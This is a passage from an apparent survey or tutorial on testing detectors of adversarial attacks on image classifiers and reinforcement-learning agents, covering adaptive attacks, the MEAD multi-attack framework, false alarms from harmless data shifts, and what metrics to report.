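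The most resistant detector randomly switched off parts of the classifier and measured how much its answers varied. It caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack, but their second attack fooled the classifier and the detector together 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they might have concluded that the detector worked.

Researchers responded to such results by testing their defences against adaptive attackers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, but nearly all were by 2020. Using only existing techniques, they nonetheless defeated all thirteen defences they examined, including the odds-ratio test from *The Odds are Odd*, and reduced accuracy substantially below what was originally claimed. The original tests often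 reused an attack that had defeated another defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences.

An adaptive test should be designed by people trying to make the detector fail, preferably a separate team. The attack that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen designed against their own curvature test cut its detection rate to 38% in one game, and a separate team might have cut it further. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says the attacker should start only after the defence is fully specified. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker must be allowed to try again.

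A low success rate for the attacker can mean that the detector is good or that the attack is weak. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) therefore reports how often the attack fools the classifier, how often an attack that fools it escapes detection, and how often both happen. For example, an attack that fools the classifier on 40% of images and escapes detection on half of those does both on 20% of all images. For an agent, the rate of fooling the classifier could be replaced by the share of episodes in which the attack lowers the return by a set amount when there is no detector.

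### Several attacks on the same input

A detection rate averaged over attacks can overstate how well a detector works against an attacker who can choose among them. For example, if four attacks each escape detection on a different 10% of images, an attacker who picks the best attack for each image escapes on 40%.

MEAD, the evaluation framework of Granese and colleagues, applies several attacks to each image and discards the altered copies that fail to fool the classifier. The detector succeeds on that image only if it catches all the rest. The attacks have four objectives. One is to increase the classifier's usual error measure, another is to make the classifier uncertain, and the other two are to move its output probabilities away from their original values.

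The table gives false positive rates on CIFAR10 when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of attacks. All the attacks have an L∞ limit. Granese and colleagues trained the attack-trained detectors only on PGD examples.

| Detector | Usual objective | Hardest single objective | All objectives together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scene statistics | 40% | 60% | 62% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 57% | 80% | 91% |
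| Kernel density and uncertainty | 92% | 96% | 97% |
| Feature squeezing | 60% | 79% | 81% |
| *MagNet* | 45% | 45% | 46% |

Most of the increase comes from adding objectives that the original tests left out. The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality also performs much worse when it has to handle all the objectives at once, which suggests that attacks with different objectives evade it on different images. *MagNet*'s results hardly change, though it raises false alarms on almost half of normal images in every column.

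MEAD scores are comparable only between tests that use the same attacks, because each added attack gives the detector another chance to fail. A detector that independently caught each of four attacks 95% of the time would catch all four only 81% of the time. The attackers in Granese and colleagues' tests don't know about the detector, so MEAD can't replace an adaptive test.

The idea also applies to agents in a simulator. The tester would start every attacker from the same state with the same random numbers, and count the detector as successful only if it caught every attack that lowered the return by at least a set amount.

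### Testing harmless change

A detector built only from normal data looks for differences from recorded operation, and many differences have nothing to do with an attack. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) studied an agent that charges and discharges a building's battery. Its hourly observations include the weather, electricity prices and the building's consumption, all taken from a year of data. Broda-Milian and colleagues compared samples using maximum mean discrepancy, which Grosse and colleagues had used on images.

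The test found differences even between samples of clean data. Clean data varies with the season, day of the week and time of day, so comparisons between consecutive months, weeks or days often failed, as did a comparison of odd and even hours. Two clean samples passed only when Broda-Milian and colleagues randomly assigned half the hours of each day to each sample.

They then compared the clean observations with attacked versions of them. One attack raised electricity consumption by nearly 10%, yet its discrepancy was lower than that of any of the 100 pairs of clean samples. The test therefore reacted to the seasons but not to a harmful attack. It did reveal the attack when they applied it to the size of the hour-to-hour changes. A real defender's task is harder than this comparison, because a defender doesn't have the original observations and must use past records. Electric cars or a changing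 climate may have made those records out of date.

A test for a car might include sensor faults, such as a frozen camera, a constant error in measured distance or missing readings. It might also include snow, if the normal recordings contain none.

A detector should also be tested after policy updates, because many detectors read the policy's responses or depend on its usual behavior. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses the same problem in image classifiers. A detector that reads a classifier's inner layers may stop working when the classifier is replaced, because different networks represent the same image differently. In a 2026 retest by Kaul and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector caught 51% of examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was missing from its training data. It caught 17% when the examples came from attacks on a different classifier. Kaul and colleagues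 were promoting a competing detector and may not have tuned the older one as carefully as its designers would have. For an agent, the tester should update the policy without changing the detector, measure false alarms and missed attacks, then recalibrate the detector and measure both again.

An alarm for unfamiliar input can be useful even when nobody is attacking, depending on the response. If a self-driving car responds by slowing down, an alarm caused by a frozen camera or unexpected snow may prevent an accident. If the car instead disconnects from its network and calls security staff, the same alarm wastes their time. Testers should therefore decide beforehand which causes justify the response, and report alarms for attacks, faults and harmless changes separately.

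The tester can also check whether a detector recognises false observations or only an agent that is performing badly. An attacked agent behaves like an unattacked agent with a worse policy, so a suitable control is to run a worse policy on true observations and count the alarms. If there are as many alarms as under attack, the detector is responding to the agent's poor behaviour or to the unusual states it reaches.

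### What to report

Suppose an attacker strikes in 1 episode in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of attacked episodes and raises false alarms in 1% of the others. In 100,000 episodes there are 95 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms are real. Catching every attack would barely change this share, but reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. In a test with equal numbers of attacked and clean episodes, which is a common design, 99% of the original detector's alarms would be real. Broda-Milian and colleagues warn that people may ignore a detector with many false alarms.

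Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. As the example shows, even 1% per episode can be too high for an agent. The following measures would give an operator more information.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False alarms | Share of clean episodes with at least one alarm |
| Detection delay | Share of attacks caught within 1, 10 and 100 steps, with missed attacks included in the total |
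| Return lost before the alarm | Difference from a clean run with the same start, up to the alarm or the end of the episode |
| Return after the response | Average return with the detector switched on and off, for both clean and attacked episodes |
| Computing time | Longest time for one step on the agent's own hardware |

The detector's longest computing time matters because one late action can cause a crash, even if the average time is low. An agent that acts 15 times a second has 67 milliseconds per step to run both its policy and the detector.

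The returns show whether the detector is worth using. Suppose that a clean episode has a return of 100, an undetected attack reduces this to 20, and switching to a cautious policy after any alarm, genuine or false, gives 80. With the rates from the example, catching attacks raises the average return by 0.057 per episode, but false alarms lower it by 0.2, so the detector makes the average return worse. It would break even only if catching an attack raised that episode's return by about 210 instead of 60, as it might if an attack could destroy the car. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) builds this trade-off into training. Its detector receives a penalty for vehicles that are still on the road and another for each false alarm, so the designer has to choose the size of the false-alarm penalty in advance.
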